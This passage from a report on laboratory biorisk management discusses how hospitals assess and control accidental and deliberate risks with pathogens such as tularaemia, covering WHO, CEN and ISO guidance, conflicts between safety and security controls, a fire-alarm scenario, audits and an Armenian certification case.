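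The low estimate for theft may well be right, so the hospital should not necessarily put theft first. The scores matter less when both remedies are cheap, since a hospital that can afford sealed centrifuge buckets and a better freezer lock does not need to rank them. The ranking matters when the hospital must choose between, say, a new safety cabinet and an electronic access system, and it then depends mostly on the assessor's opinion about thieves.

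### Why a thief is not like a failing tube

More data would help with the problem described so far, but thieves also respond to what the laboratory does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are three ways to steal the bacteria. Taking them from the unlocked freezer works 60% of the time, taking a culture from the incubator works 50% of the time, and taking one from the waste waiting for sterilisation works 40% of the time.

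Suppose the hospital fits a good lock that cuts the chance of a successful theft from the freezer from 60% to 10%. An employee who knows the laboratory will go to the incubator instead, where the chance of success is 50%, so the lock reduces the risk only from 60% to 50%. An assessor who assumes that the thief will still go to the freezer will wrongly record a fall to 10%. Accidents don't adapt in this way. If sealed centrifuge buckets cut the chance of bacteria escaping from a broken tube from 60% to 10%, the laboratory gets the whole benefit, because preventing a leak in the centrifuge does not cause one at the incubator.

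A thief's adaptation can also help the laboratory. A thief who finds the freezer locked may give up, in which case the lock reduces the risk by more than the assessor expected. Whether adaptation helps or harms, the hospital cannot calculate the lock's effect by multiplying the old likelihood of theft by the quality of the lock.

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, has raised this objection against a formula that is common in the analysis of terrorism:

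risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In this formula, threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the resulting harm. Cox points out that the factors depend on one another, since attackers prefer targets that are both weak and valuable. Protecting one target better therefore changes the probability of an attack on the others. Cox and Gerald Brown later argued that even an expert who is good at estimating probabilities can misjudge the risk of an attack, because attackers may know things the expert does not. In the hospital, for example, a technician who plans to take a tube next month knows that the likelihood is not 1.

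WHO notes that accidental release is also hard to assess, because it involves human factors. A worker who trusts the sealed buckets may load them carelessly, which could cancel some of the benefit. But unlike an attacker, the worker is not trying to defeat the buckets, and the effect should show up in the breakage records within a few years.

The objection applies most strongly to claims about the yearly probability of a theft, and less to decisions about which security control to add next. Cox suggests modelling the attacker's best response to each defence. A hospital can do a simple version of this without mathematics, by asking which route would be easiest for an attacker once each proposed control was in place.

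### Ways to manage without a reliable probability

Laboratories still have to decide how to protect their material, and specialists have developed several ways to do so without an exact probability.

One approach is to work from scenarios. Sandia National Laboratories advises assessors to match what is worth stealing or destroying with the people who might want to do it. An unhappy employee might take a culture to make a spouse ill, or a competitor might pay someone on the staff to destroy a strain. Where little information about local criminals exists, the assessors can invent plausible adversaries, preferably with help from the police. APHL's *Laboratory Biosecurity Risk Assessment Tool*, a guide for public health and clinical laboratories, gives managers a list of possible scenarios, weaknesses and remedies. Managers can use the results to design security drills. Scenarios make the discussion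 concrete, but the team can miss threats it doesn't imagine, and the list does not show how much to spend on each item.

A second approach is to assess vulnerability, or what would happen if someone did try. Sandia National Laboratories gives assessors a long list of questions about physical security, staff, inventory, information and transport, such as whether anyone could tell that a freezer had been opened, whether the people who have access to a room need it, and whether the inventory names a person who is currently accountable for the material. An outsider can check the answers, which is a big advantage over guesses about motive. CEN recommends performance tests of the security system, which give further evidence of whether the locks, alarms and procedures work together. But every laboratory has weaknesses, and without some idea of who might exploit them, a laboratory could spend a lot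 of money protecting material that nobody wants.

A third approach is to score risks relative to one another. Sandia National Laboratories' BioRAM (BioRisk Assessment Model) software does this, for example. An early version, BioRAM 2.0, deals only with the theft of a biological agent for use in an attack. The user answers questions about the agents in the building, the possible adversaries and the weaknesses of the facility. The software scores each answer, weights the scores and adds them up. The weights come from the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare criteria two at a time to decide how much each should count.

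The weights in BioRAM 2.0 differ between four types of adversary: an insider, a single outsider, a large group of outsiders, and an insider working with an outsider. This partly answers Cox's objection, because a fence matters far more against a stranger than against a technician. The software gives each combination of agent and adversary at a facility a "threat potential" from 0 to 4. It also gives each agent a consequence score from 0 to 4, based on harm to people or animals, economic damage and psychological impact. The user can then plot the two scores against each other.

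The threat potential combines how attractive the agent is as a weapon, how capable the adversary is and how weak the facility is. It does not measure how often such an adversary turns up, so a score of 2 does not correspond to one theft in any particular number of years. The hospital can use the scores to see that its tularaemia stock needs more protection than its *Brucella*, if both went through the same questions, but not to decide whether to worry more about theft than about a centrifuge accident. Sandia National Laboratories' *Tools for laboratory biorisk officers* says that the current models take account of the likelihood of local malicious activity, so they require some judgment about people.

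Some specialists would keep probability in the assessment. Rivera, in *A Bioterror Risk-Assessment Methodology*, argued that security at bioscience institutions needs an "intellectually defensible" assessment of both probability and consequences. Even a rough estimate of likelihood can reflect whether adversaries want an agent and could get it elsewhere, which an assessment based only on how bad an attack would be cannot. Tularaemia bacteria, for example, occur in wild hares and rabbits, so a determined person may not need the hospital's freezer. Sandia National Laboratories tells assessors to consider how many other sources of an agent exist, and allows them to exclude material that is common in nature or that adversaries have no interest in.

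### WHO's rating by consequence

WHO nevertheless comes close to such an assessment. Its 2024 biosecurity guidance says that for biosecurity risks "the likelihood component might be disregarded", so that assessors mainly consider the consequences. WHO acknowledges that this differs from its own biosafety manual, and explains that the intentions of a person who wants laboratory material are difficult to identify. Oddly, the glossary carefully defines the likelihood of a security incident as the possibility that a defined actor chooses a tactic and successfully exploits a weakness to reach a target. This definition treats the thief as someone who makes choices and would have been a good basis for a method.

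The guidance includes an assessment template, which WHO (2026) also provides as a separate form. Assessors first use a decision tree to find out whether the work involves research or material that could do serious harm. This includes research whose published results could be misused, a danger that an assessment of stored samples can easily miss. Assessors then answer questions about staff, buildings, inventory and information, including whether debt, drug abuse, jealousy or a dismissal might affect security. Finally, they consider what incidents could occur, how and where they could happen, and who might cause them.

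The rating that follows uses consequences alone and has five levels, from negligible consequences and very low risk to serious consequences and very high risk. If the hospital decides that an attack with its tularaemia bacteria would be serious, the risk is very high, however trustworthy the staff are. Under the template, the hospital should then consider alternatives to the work, and put comprehensive controls in place if it goes ahead. Rating by consequences alone avoids the guess that reversed the ranking in the invented example. A laboratory with dangerous material has to protect it, and its manager cannot avoid this by arguing that thefts never happen there.

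The method runs into difficulty when the laboratory rates the risk again after adding controls. A lock makes theft less likely, but it does not make an attack with the stolen bacteria less harmful. The likelihood that WHO mentions at the two lowest levels of the second rating is the likelihood of harm once an incident has occurred. Read literally, the template would leave the risk at very high however good the hospital's lock was. Replacing the bacteria with a weakened strain would lower the rating, and WHO recommends considering such changes before the assessment starts. In practice, assessors will presumably lower the rating for the lock as well, and so estimate likelihood without writing it down.

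A fixed rating by consequence is still a sensible way to set a minimum level of security, but vulnerability analysis is probably a better guide to how much to spend above that minimum. WHO still uses likelihood to rate accidents, so "high" means different things on the two forms and the committee cannot compare them.

### Two assessments in one file

The people who build biorisk assessment tools mostly keep safety and security assessments separate. Sandia National Laboratories says the two processes are very similar, but separate assessments are "still necessary" because their objectives differ. In both, assessors define the situation, define the risks, characterise them, decide whether they are acceptable and apply controls if needed. The safety assessment starts from the microbe, the people or animals it could infect and the laboratory procedures, while the security assessment starts from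 the things worth taking, the people who might take them and the weaknesses of the building.

The same object can therefore appear in both assessments for unrelated reasons. A centrifuge can spray bacteria into a worker's face, and someone can also steal it. According to Sandia, the theft could halt a researcher's work, and could endanger the public if the thief used the centrifuge to release an agent. In one Sandia training exercise, a team of seven grows the SARS virus in 15-litre volumes for a vaccine study. One team member is pregnant, which raises the likelihood of infection in the safety assessment. Another has become irrational and aggressive after losing an expected promotion. An assessor looking only for safety problems might treat this behaviour as a personnel matter and overlook the security risk.

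Sandia's software is divided the same way, with one BioRAM tool for biosafety and another for biosecurity. *Biosafety Risk Assessment Methodology* (Caskey, Gaudioso and Salerno) covers the safety of workers and of people and animals nearby, and *BioRAM Security User Guide* (Caskey, Astuto Gribble and colleagues) covers the security tool.

ISO's 2026 guide, ISO/TS 7446, comes closer to a single assessment. One section on identifying hazards and threats leads into one section on risk assessment, and an annex covers the identification and characterisation of biorisk as a whole. But like CEN's note on physical security, the guide also has a second assessment, under the heading "Inventory security risk assessment" in the part on biological materials. It defines "graded protection" as layers of security that increase around a valuable asset, with the strongest measures for the assets at highest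 risk. This approach starts from the thing to protect, as security specialists do.

Confidentiality is also a practical reason to keep some of the work separate. CEN wants the work team to help identify hazards, and staff at risk to hear the results. This helps prevent accidents, since a worker who knows how the centrifuge leaks can avoid the leak. But a security assessment lists the easiest ways to steal the bacteria, and may note which colleagues have money problems. WHO therefore wants as little overlap as possible between the people who do high-risk research and the people who assess its security, and it wants the assessors to sign a confidentiality declaration. Because most of the team should not see the security assessment, the hospital would need at least a restricted annex, written by a different group of people.

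Merging the two assessments is still useful because both need the same description of the work and the same inventory. The same committee can decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and one action plan can cover both the sealed buckets and the freezer lock, with names and dates for each. Sandia National Laboratories similarly recommends reviewing the two sets of results independently and managing the controls jointly. WHO adds that if either assessment identifies high-consequence research or material, the laboratory should carry out or review the other one.

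The link between accidents and deliberate acts matters because many incidents begin as one and end as the other. WHO's definition of an accident includes careless acts that lead to a theft, which presumably covers leaving a freezer unlocked. Conversely, a thief who does not know how to handle a tube may cause an outbreak by dropping it. If two departments keep separate files, each could assume that the other has dealt with these cases.

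In practice, the shared assessment is two assessments in one file, one for accidents and one for deliberate acts. They begin and end the same way, but the steps in the middle, where assessors work out what could go wrong and how likely it is, need different information and usually different people. A laboratory loses little by admitting this. Scoring both on the same scale would be a mistake, because the committee would see a 9 and a 5 without knowing that one came from twenty years of breakage records and the other from a hunch about the staff.

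## Controls that serve both aims and controls that conflict

Once the hospital has assessed the tularaemia work, it has to choose locks, write procedures and train its staff. Many of these controls reduce the risk of both accidents and theft, while some mainly reduce one. A few conflict, because a measure that helps prevent accidents can also make theft easier.

The table gives the main clauses in CWA 15793 and the closest ones in ISO 35001.

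| Control | CWA 15793 | ISO 35001 | Effect on accidents | Effect on deliberate acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and smaller stocks | 4.4.4.2, 4.5.3 | 8.5 | Staff know what could spill, and less can | Staff notice missing tubes, and there is less to steal |
| Restricted access | 4.4.1.5, 4.4.4.8.4 | 8.4 | Keeps untrained people out | Keeps thieves out |
| Training | 4.4.2.4 | 7.3.1 | Fewer mistakes | Staff recognise suspicious behaviour |
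| Transport rules | 4.4.4.9 | 8.10 | Fewer leaks | Fewer diverted parcels |
| Protective equipment | 4.4.4.5.4 | 8.7 | Protects the wearer | Almost none |
| Vaccination | 4.4.4.6.1 | 7.1.1 | Fewer infections | Almost none |
| Background checks | 4.4.2.1, 4.4.4.7.1 | 7.2.2 | Small | Keeps some risky people out |
| Information security | 4.4.4.8.5 | 7.5.4 | Small | Hides what a thief needs to know |

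### Controls that help against both

CEN requires laboratories to keep an accurate, current inventory of their agents and toxins and to store the records securely with a backup. The inventory should include patient specimens and infected animals as well as cultures. It helps staff notice a missing tube, and if a freezer fails and tubes leak, those cleaning up can use it to check what was in them.

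However, an inventory only counts tubes. An employee could take a little from a tube, put the tube back and grow more bacteria from the sample, and the next count would still be correct. WHO noted in *Biorisk management* (2006) that microbes are much harder to detect and measure than chemicals and nuclear materials. An inventory is therefore better at revealing misplaced tubes and stolen boxes than theft by a careful insider.

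Holding smaller stocks reduces both safety and security risks at the source, and CEN requires laboratories to minimise the quantities they hold. In a note, it also suggests safer substitutes and fewer handling steps. In 2024 WHO listed other ways to reduce these risks, such as working with killed microbes or using tests that detect genetic material instead of growing the microbe. These measures can mean losing something of scientific value. In 2006 WHO described scientists as temporary custodians of collections whose future value they can only estimate. A laboratory can usually destroy surplus copies of a strain with little loss, but should think harder before destroying the last one.

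Restricted access also serves both aims. WHO gave self-closing doors, break-resistant windows and separation from busy corridors as examples of shared controls. It added that a standby generator keeps both the ventilation and the security system running. Under CEN's rules, a single locked door can keep out untrained and unauthorised people, as well as anyone who has not complied with the vaccination policy or does not meet the staff reliability policy. With electronic passes, a hospital can check all of this at the card reader.

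Safety and security training mostly share administration rather than content. CEN asks for one programme of biorisk training, with refresher courses, records and checks that the training worked. But learning to load a centrifuge does not teach staff to recognise a colleague who is being pressured by a criminal. Security probably needs more of the training time at first because, as WHO notes, many professional qualifications do not cover it. *Novel Dutch Self-Assessment Biosecurity Toolkit to Identify Biorisk Gaps* describes an imaginary university hospital whose laboratory staff fully understand the safety risks of their samples but are less aware that someone could misuse them.

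CEN's clause on transport covers packaging and labels, but also choosing a trustworthy carrier and checking that a request comes from an approved facility with a legitimate reason. The sender should also be able to trace the parcel. For high-risk material, CEN mentions tracking and confirmation of receipt, which would alert the sender if a parcel went missing for any reason.

### Controls aimed mainly at one side

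Gloves, gowns and respirators protect their wearers but do not prevent theft. CEN wants laboratories to supply them to everyone who needs them, including visitors, and to deal with the hazards the equipment creates, such as clumsy hands or poor vision. It also says that protective equipment should never replace reasonable engineering controls and procedures.

Vaccination similarly has no security benefit, and would even protect a member of staff who stole the microbe. The laboratory must decide which groups need vaccination. CEN also advises having a policy for people who do not respond to a vaccine, because vaccines do not work for everyone.

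Background checks mainly serve security. CEN lets the risk assessment determine how thorough they are. References may be enough for some posts. For others, where the law allows, the laboratory may check identity, immigration status, criminal records, finances and membership of organisations hostile to biological research. WHO adds career gaps, activity on social networks and misuse of drugs or alcohol, and recommends further checks after hiring. Some of this also matters for safety, since a drunk technician can cause an accident at a centrifuge. WHO warns that checks can disadvantage candidates from other countries, whose records are harder to obtain and assess.

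CEN requires a procedure for identifying sensitive information and controlling access to it, on the grounds that a laboratory's information can be as valuable or dangerous as its microbes. The suggested measures include firewalls, rules on laptops and cameras, and thorough destruction of discarded files. Some of these measures also serve safety. WHO lists unauthorised access to networked laboratory equipment as a security incident, and an intruder who switched off a containment laboratory's ventilation could cause a release.

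A laboratory can add any of these one-sided controls without weakening the other side much. Four other pairs of controls are harder to combine.

### Emergency exits and locked doors

A locked door slows a thief, but it also slows a worker escaping a fire. CEN advises in clause 4.4.5.2 that emergency plans cover access and exit, including "the ability to override access controls as appropriate". It also wants exit routes to avoid areas of higher biosafety or biosecurity. Such routes serve both safety and security, because an escape route past the pathogen freezer would expose evacuees to infection and give them a chance to steal.

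Rescuers, by contrast, need to get in. WHO wanted laboratories to admit firefighters while keeping uninterrupted control of the biological material, but did not explain how.

One solution is to lock the material separately, so that the room doors can open for everyone while the freezers stay locked. *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* (LeDuc, Anderson and colleagues, 2009) reports that freezers holding high-risk pathogens in US level 4 laboratories usually have their own access system, which records who takes material out. Cameras can start recording when someone opens a freezer. Cultures in an incubator or on a bench remain exposed unless the laboratory also locks the incubator and limits what staff leave out.

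### Warning signs and hidden freezers

People who might be exposed to a hazard need to know about it, but the same information could help a thief. In clause 4.4.3, CEN requires laboratories to give staff adequate and current information on biorisks, and suggests also informing emergency services, cleaners and representatives of the local community. In clause 4.5.2, it advises checking documents before release so that details such as "specific freezer locations of pathogen repositories" are not disclosed by accident.

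The sign on a laboratory door has to serve both biosafety and biosecurity. Laboratories used to name the microbe on it, but by 2006 WHO recommended, for security reasons, giving only the containment level, the responsible investigator's name and telephone number, and emergency contacts. *A framework for evaluating biosafety and biosecurity in national network* (2026), an Indian scheme for scoring level 3 laboratories, similarly specifies the level, the name of a responsible person and a telephone number. Virginia Tech, a US university, requires hazard information and emergency contacts on the door and handles the list of agents separately, citing security.

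These signs can indirectly reveal the microbe. Anyone who reads the investigator's name can look up their publications and learn which microbe they study. CEN also advises marking areas that people may enter only after vaccination, and a sign that names the vaccine nearly identifies the microbe. WHO's 2006 model sign has a space for the investigator's home telephone number, which fits badly with CEN's requirement for a policy on the personal security of staff, including when they are away from the laboratory. A duty number answered day and night would avoid this problem and be more reliable in an emergency.

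The compromise works because different people need different details. A visitor needs to know that the room is dangerous, a technician needs to know that the danger is tularaemia and what the early symptoms are, and only a few people need to know which shelf holds the stock. The drawback is that firefighters and ambulance crews have to reach someone by telephone to find out what they face, unless the hospital has briefed them in advance.

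### Reporting mistakes and screening staff

Laboratories learn about most small accidents only if staff report them, so clause 4.4.4.7 of CWA 15793 advises them to avoid a "blame culture" and protect workers who report accidents or unsafe behaviour. Under the same heading, CWA 15793 requires a policy on staff reliability and measures for excluding people, which may include cancelling their passes and, if necessary, physically removing them at once.

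A technician who miscounts the tubes and finds the mistake a week later may hesitate to report it. The safety officer would welcome the report, but a security officer might see an unexplained discrepancy that went unreported for a week. If the technician expects to lose access to the laboratory, it is easier to keep quiet, and the hospital then loses information that both officers need. CEN does not explain how a laboratory should distinguish an honest mistake from a sign of unreliability.

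The conflict is sharper for personal problems. WHO wants staff to feel trusted enough to discuss debts, illness and drug or alcohol misuse, and wants employers to support them. But it also lists finances, drug misuse and medical conditions among the things to check when screening existing staff, so an employee in debt could reasonably fear that asking for help would start a security review. CEN says the laboratory's worker health programme should keep health information confidential, which would limit what the nurse can tell the security manager.

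Screening also produces many false alarms, because even a fairly good test for a very rare intention will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one worker in 10,000 intends to steal a pathogen, and that a screening programme flags 80% of such people and 5% of everyone else. In a laboratory with 200 staff, the programme would flag about ten innocent people, although the chance that the laboratory employs even one would-be thief is about 2%. Colleagues will notice how the laboratory treats the people it flags.

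People who want stricter oversight have often asked for both approaches. *Oversight Without Obstruction* (Manuel, 2008) reports several specialists' views on US high-containment laboratories. Richard Ebright, a laboratory director at Rutgers University, wanted psychological testing, unannounced inspections, full video surveillance and two people present whenever anyone handles a virus. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher, suggested learning from the reporting systems of the aviation, nuclear and chemical industries so that laboratories could share their experiences. These proposals are compatible in principle, but workers will probably report less if they expect inspectors to look for someone to blame.

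The most useful safeguards come from WHO, which recommends no-fault and anonymous reporting. It also recommends that laboratories investigate concerns about a colleague and let the accused person reply, because someone with a grudge could otherwise misuse the system. A laboratory could add a written rule that it will never exclude someone solely for an honest and prompt report, but may do so for concealment or falsified records. CEN also allows temporary exclusion, so a laboratory can move someone to other work during a crisis and let them return. Staff are more likely to accept this if the laboratory treats it like sick leave.

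However, a dishonest employee could abuse no-fault reporting by passing off a stolen tube as a miscount, so the laboratory still has to investigate missing material even when it does not punish the person who reported it.

### Sharing lessons and hiding weaknesses

Under clause 4.5.4.1 of CWA 15793, incident investigations should include regular feedback to staff. But a full account of how someone got through a faulty door also shows other people how to do it, and clause 4.4.4.8.5 requires the laboratory to control such information.

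In 2024 WHO acknowledged that rules may prohibit publishing lessons from some incidents. Researchers also withhold information voluntarily. *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories* reports on self-assessments by 32 laboratories in 18 European countries in 2016 and 2017. The published results show that many laboratories had trouble handling needles and other sharp objects safely, but they omit anything related to possible security problems, as well as details that would identify the laboratories. Each omission like this may be sensible, but together they leave laboratories with far more published evidence about accidents than about security failures.

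Removing details from an incident report can also make its lessons less useful. *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches*, from the British policy institute Chatham House, points out that level 3 laboratories range from small hospital diagnostic units to large research centres that do potentially high-consequence experiments with animals. Reasonable precautions also depend on whether the microbe is common in the local environment, as anthrax is in some countries. Readers therefore need to know what kind of laboratory had the incident and where, but in a country with only two or three such laboratories, those details would be enough to identify it.

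Delaying publication solves part of the problem. The hospital can warn its own staff at once, repair the door, and then publish the cause and the remedy. This is harder when other laboratories use the same equipment, because they may still have the faulty lock when the report appears. In that case the hospital should tell the manufacturer, the regulator and the other users privately before it publishes anything. It could write this procedure down when it decides who receives each kind of incident report, as CEN recommends.

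### Who settles a conflict

CEN directly mentions conflicts between biosafety and biosecurity only once, in a note to the clause on physical security. The note advises laboratories to coordinate biosecurity measures with biosafety measures "to manage and minimize conflicting priorities". This is not a requirement, and CEN does not specify which should give way. The clauses on safety have no matching note, which suggests that CEN expected security to adapt to existing safety measures.

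Two other provisions help a little. The policy gives biorisk management precedence without ranking biosafety against biosecurity, since both are part of it. That precedence does not extend over health and safety, so a manager cannot cite the policy to put the security of a freezer above ordinary fire safety. The law also takes precedence over the agreement, and fire regulations will often decide whether a laboratory may lock an exit.

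Beyond that, the committee and the managers decide. They have to agree before an emergency such as a fire, because the committee cannot meet during one. The advisor can stop the work, but this helps only when stopping is safe.

WHO discusses the problem more openly in its 2024 guidance. It says that safety and security controls can interfere with one another, and that someone needs to decide when site security comes before containment in an emergency. It advises laboratories to set priorities according to risk, consider alternatives and plan ahead, but it doesn't propose an order of priority either.

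Some laboratories have written their own rule for emergencies. Mississippi State University's *Physical Security*, for example, puts human life and the health of staff and the surrounding community ahead of biosecurity. Staff can remember this rule under stress, which is a large advantage. But it is less simple than it looks, because biosecurity is also mainly meant to protect the community. If a thief could start an epidemic with the contents of a freezer, either choice puts lives at risk. The rule still gives the right answer in most emergencies, because the danger from smoke is certain and immediate, while theft is only possible.

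### A fire alarm in the containment suite

Suppose the hospital does its tularaemia work in a level 3 suite, and national law restricts who may hold the bacteria. At nine in the evening, the fire alarm sounds while two technicians are working inside, and nobody knows yet whether there is a fire. One technician has an open culture in a safety cabinet, and the freezer and incubator contain more.

If there is a fire in a level 3 suite with two technicians inside, they should leave at once. The one at the cabinet can put the lid on the culture if it takes only a second or two. The doors have to open from the inside without a pass, and the committee should approve this even though it weakens security. The suite may lose some containment while its doors are open, but two people trapped in smoke would be much worse.

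The hospital has to fit the freezer and incubator with locks that stay locked during a fire alarm or power cut, whereas the exit doors must open if the power fails. An electrician who connected every lock to the same circuit would get one of these wrong. This mistake is easy to make when the safety department orders the doors and the security department orders the freezer lock.

When the alarm releases the doors, anyone in the corridor can walk into the suite. If this happens four times a year for 15 minutes each time, the suite is open for an hour a year. That short total understates the risk, because a thief can choose when the doors open by setting off the alarm. The hospital should therefore have a guard watch the exit from a safe place and keep the cameras running. The guard should not stop or search people who are escaping. This means a technician could leave with a tube in a pocket,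 and the hospital has to accept that it might discover this only afterwards.

The technicians may have bacteria on their gowns, so they should not join the crowd in the car park. CEN wants plans to cover the safe removal and treatment of contaminated people. Here that means a separate meeting point where the technicians can take off their gowns and wash.

When the fire brigade arrives, it will first ask whether anyone is still inside. The hospital can answer from the entry log if staff can reach it. Virginia Tech requires a log for level 3 laboratories and allows a written one, which staff must keep just inside the first door of the entrance room. A paper log kept there would be hard to consult during a fire, so an electronic record that the hospital can read from elsewhere is better.

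If someone is missing, the firefighters should go in immediately. The duty officer tells them about the bacteria and what to wear, but does not make them wait for a security escort. If everyone is out, the firefighters can be more cautious. They may be able to fight the fire from the corridor while the duty officer explains where the cultures are. CEN mentions that uncontrolled use of fire water could increase the risk. The water could carry bacteria out of the suite. If the fire threatens to spread to the wards, the firefighters have to enter anyway.

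After the fire or false alarm, nobody goes back to work until the advisor has checked that the suite is safe and, for security, someone has counted the tubes, looked at the freezer's access record and reviewed the camera footage. If a tube is missing, the hospital treats it as a possible theft and calls the police. If the alarm was false, the hospital should find out who set it off and why.

The committee therefore decides to let people out and rescuers in first, keep the material behind its own locks, and check for theft later. CEN's text allows a different decision, although a plan that left the exits locked would probably break fire regulations. The committee should also test its plan in a drill with the fire brigade and security staff, which is the easiest way to find out whether the freezer opens when the alarm sounds. In the European survey, only 11 of the 32 laboratories fully met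 the criteria for emergency provision, so many had probably not worked through such a case in detail.

### One system or two departments

The fire example supports one argument for a merged system, which is that someone has to consider the exit doors and the freezer lock as parts of the same plan. Two departments working separately could each do their job properly and still produce a room that locks people in or a freezer that thieves can open. CEN's rules require emergency planning to cover safety, security and medical issues together, so an auditor could ask to see that plan.

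The best-documented case of conflict is the dispute over a "two-person rule", which would require at least two people in a level 4 laboratory whenever anyone is working there. The proposal gained support after a laboratory worker was accused of involvement in the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. The directors of all the major US level 4 laboratories discussed it in 2008. LeDuc and colleagues explain that a second person is often present during the day anyway, but in the evenings, at weekends and when one person finishes early, someone would have to stay only to watch. The directors expected this to cause time pressure, stress and distraction, which make mistakes more likely.

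They still saw value in a second person for handling animals (especially primates), working on ladders, moving heavy objects and supervising trainees. For security in general, they preferred video monitoring. An observer outside can see both an injured worker and a suspicious act, and the laboratory can keep the recordings as evidence.

This is a good solution, but the evidence for it is thin. LeDuc and colleagues give no figures on accidents or thefts with and without a second person, and the directors had an interest in avoiding a rule that would take up their staff's time. An observer behind a screen cannot catch someone who faints, and may not be able to tell which tube a worker has picked up. Ebright's proposal to have both cameras and a second person would cover more of these cases, but it would require more staff and expose more people to the microbe.

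The case also gives only partial support to a merged management system. The directors could weigh the two risks because they were responsible for both. A university president with separate safety and security departments has the same authority and could settle the fire question in one sentence, as Mississippi State University did. In 2024 WHO accepted that some institutions will separate the roles and have two committees, provided the teams communicate and cooperate well.

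A single system can also settle conflicts without enough debate. If most committee members come from biosafety, they may choose the option that favors safety each time without noticing that it weakens security. A separate security department would object, and someone senior would have to hear both arguments. Nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements directly, so the claim that merged systems resolve conflicts better rests on reasoning and a few examples.

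The case for integration is strongest for emergencies and door signs, where a laboratory needs one set of instructions that everybody knows in advance. It is weaker for staff reporting and screening, where some separation is useful because a worker is more likely to admit a mistake or an illness to someone who does not also decide on security clearances. A hospital with separate safety and security departments could get most of the benefit by having one manager approve the emergency plan, the signs and the incident procedure, and by including both departments in its fire drills.

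## Audits, certification and uptake

By this point the hospital has a committee, a risk assessment, locks on its freezer and a fire plan, but nobody has checked whether staff use any of them. ISO 35001 requires the hospital to check this itself, through internal audits and management reviews. If the hospital also wants a certificate, it must pay an outside company to audit the system.

### Checks inside the laboratory

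Clause 9 of ISO 35001 covers an organisation's checks on itself. Morris (2024) explains in *Worth the risk?*, an article on New Zealand laboratories, that an internal audit must consider whether the biorisk management system meets both ISO 35001 and the organisation's own requirements. For example, ISO 35001 requires a hospital to keep an inventory of its tularaemia tubes, while the hospital's own procedure might tell staff to count them every month. If the record for April is missing, the auditor notes a non-conformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, even if every tube is in its place.

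An auditor usually learns more by following a few items through the system than by reading every procedure. For the freezer, the auditor could look on the shelf for a tube listed in the inventory, which would show whether it is missing, and then look up another tube from the shelf in the inventory, which would show whether anyone recorded it. The auditor might also ask the technician who last handled the tube what to do if it breaks, and then check the technician's training record. A small laboratory may struggle to find an independent auditor, because the person who knows the procedures best probably wrote them. Two hospitals could solve this by auditing each other.

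Top management then reviews the system under clause 9.3. It must judge how well the system meets the organisation's objectives and consider internal and external changes, such as a new pathogen or a budget cut. Morris gives the example of a review committee of senior leaders, biosafety committee members and laboratory workers, who record each action and assign it to a named person. In response to the missing April count, management could pay for a barcode scanner or decide that a count every three months is enough for the risk. The auditor can't make that choice because it involves spending money and accepting risk.

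Internal audits are easy to neglect because a late one causes no immediate harm. Morris reports that in the study of Indonesian university laboratories, performance evaluation scored lowest of all the clauses, mainly because most of the laboratories had not audited their own systems.

### What an outside auditor looks at

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, as ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* explains. Certification bodies, most of them commercial companies, carry out the audits and issue the certificates. National accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, check that the certifiers are competent and impartial. A certifier can also audit against a standard for which it holds no accreditation, in which case the certificate's credibility depends on the certifier's reputation.

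Laboratories can also be accredited, but accreditation usually concerns the quality of their results. A medical laboratory accredited to ISO 15189 has shown that it can produce reliable test results, but this doesn't show that it could prevent the theft of stored samples.

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) also uses "certification" for checks on a particular high-containment facility, including its airflow, air pressure, filters, safety cabinets and alarms. Engineers make many of these checks with instruments, whereas an ISO 35001 auditor mostly reads documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that the procedures are in use. In the hospital's level 3 suite, the auditor could compare the list of authorised staff with the door log and ask for the latest filter test, but would not test the filter.

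Garbuglia and colleagues point out that, under existing certification systems, nobody has the power to check whether a laboratory building is structurally sound or to examine each laboratory's work closely, which limits what a certificate can prove. They also describe the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in the United Kingdom, which investigators linked to a damaged wastewater pipe at a high-containment site. ISO 35001 has a clause on maintenance and inspection, so an auditor could have asked for the pipe's inspection records, and missing records would have been a warning. But an auditor would probably have accepted tidy records even if the pipe was leaking. Engineering tests have the opposite weakness, because a filter that passes today may fail next year if nobody is responsible for replacing it. A high-containment laboratory therefore needs both audits and engineering tests.

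### A certificate in Armenia

The Armenian veterinary laboratory with the leadership gaps discussed earlier is a rare case with a detailed published account, *Implementation of a Biorisk Management System in Armenia for ISO 35001:2019 Certification*, by two of its staff, Hrant Danelyan and Pertsh Tumanyan. It is the Reference Laboratory for Especially Dangerous Pathogens in Yerevan, which tests animals for infectious diseases and confirms results from smaller laboratories in the country's ten regions.

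The laboratory was well equipped before it began. In 2016 it had acquired a new building in collaboration with a US Defense Department programme to reduce biological threats. Most of the building met biosafety level 2 standards, and several rooms had the negative air pressure typical of level 3. Staff needed a keycard to enter the secure areas and a fingerprint to open the pathogen store, and police officers guarded the site.

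A consultant compared the laboratory's practices with ISO 35001 in 2021, scoring 54 requirements as met, partly met or not met.

| Section of ISO 35001 | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of the organisation | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Leadership | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Planning | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Support | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Operation | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Performance evaluation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Improvement | 0 | 2 | 1 |
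| Total | 6 | 35 | 13 |

The laboratory did worst on planning because it had not assessed its biorisks at all. In operation, which includes physical security, waste and emergency drills, it failed no requirement outright. The staff seem to have had good equipment and sensible habits, but had not worked out on paper which risks their controls were meant to reduce. The scores are approximate. For example, the consultant marked the requirement for a biorisk management committee as met, yet the recommended actions include setting one up.

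The laboratory then spent a year preparing for certification. It completed 11 documents, five of which cover how the system is run: the method for assessing biorisks, internal audits, non-conformities, corrective actions and management review. Three more deal with sensitive information and one with medical waste. The other two are separate biosafety and biosecurity plans, although the standard covers both subjects. A specialist working under the US programme delivered 40 training courses. Staff also learned to audit their own system and corrected the faults they found.

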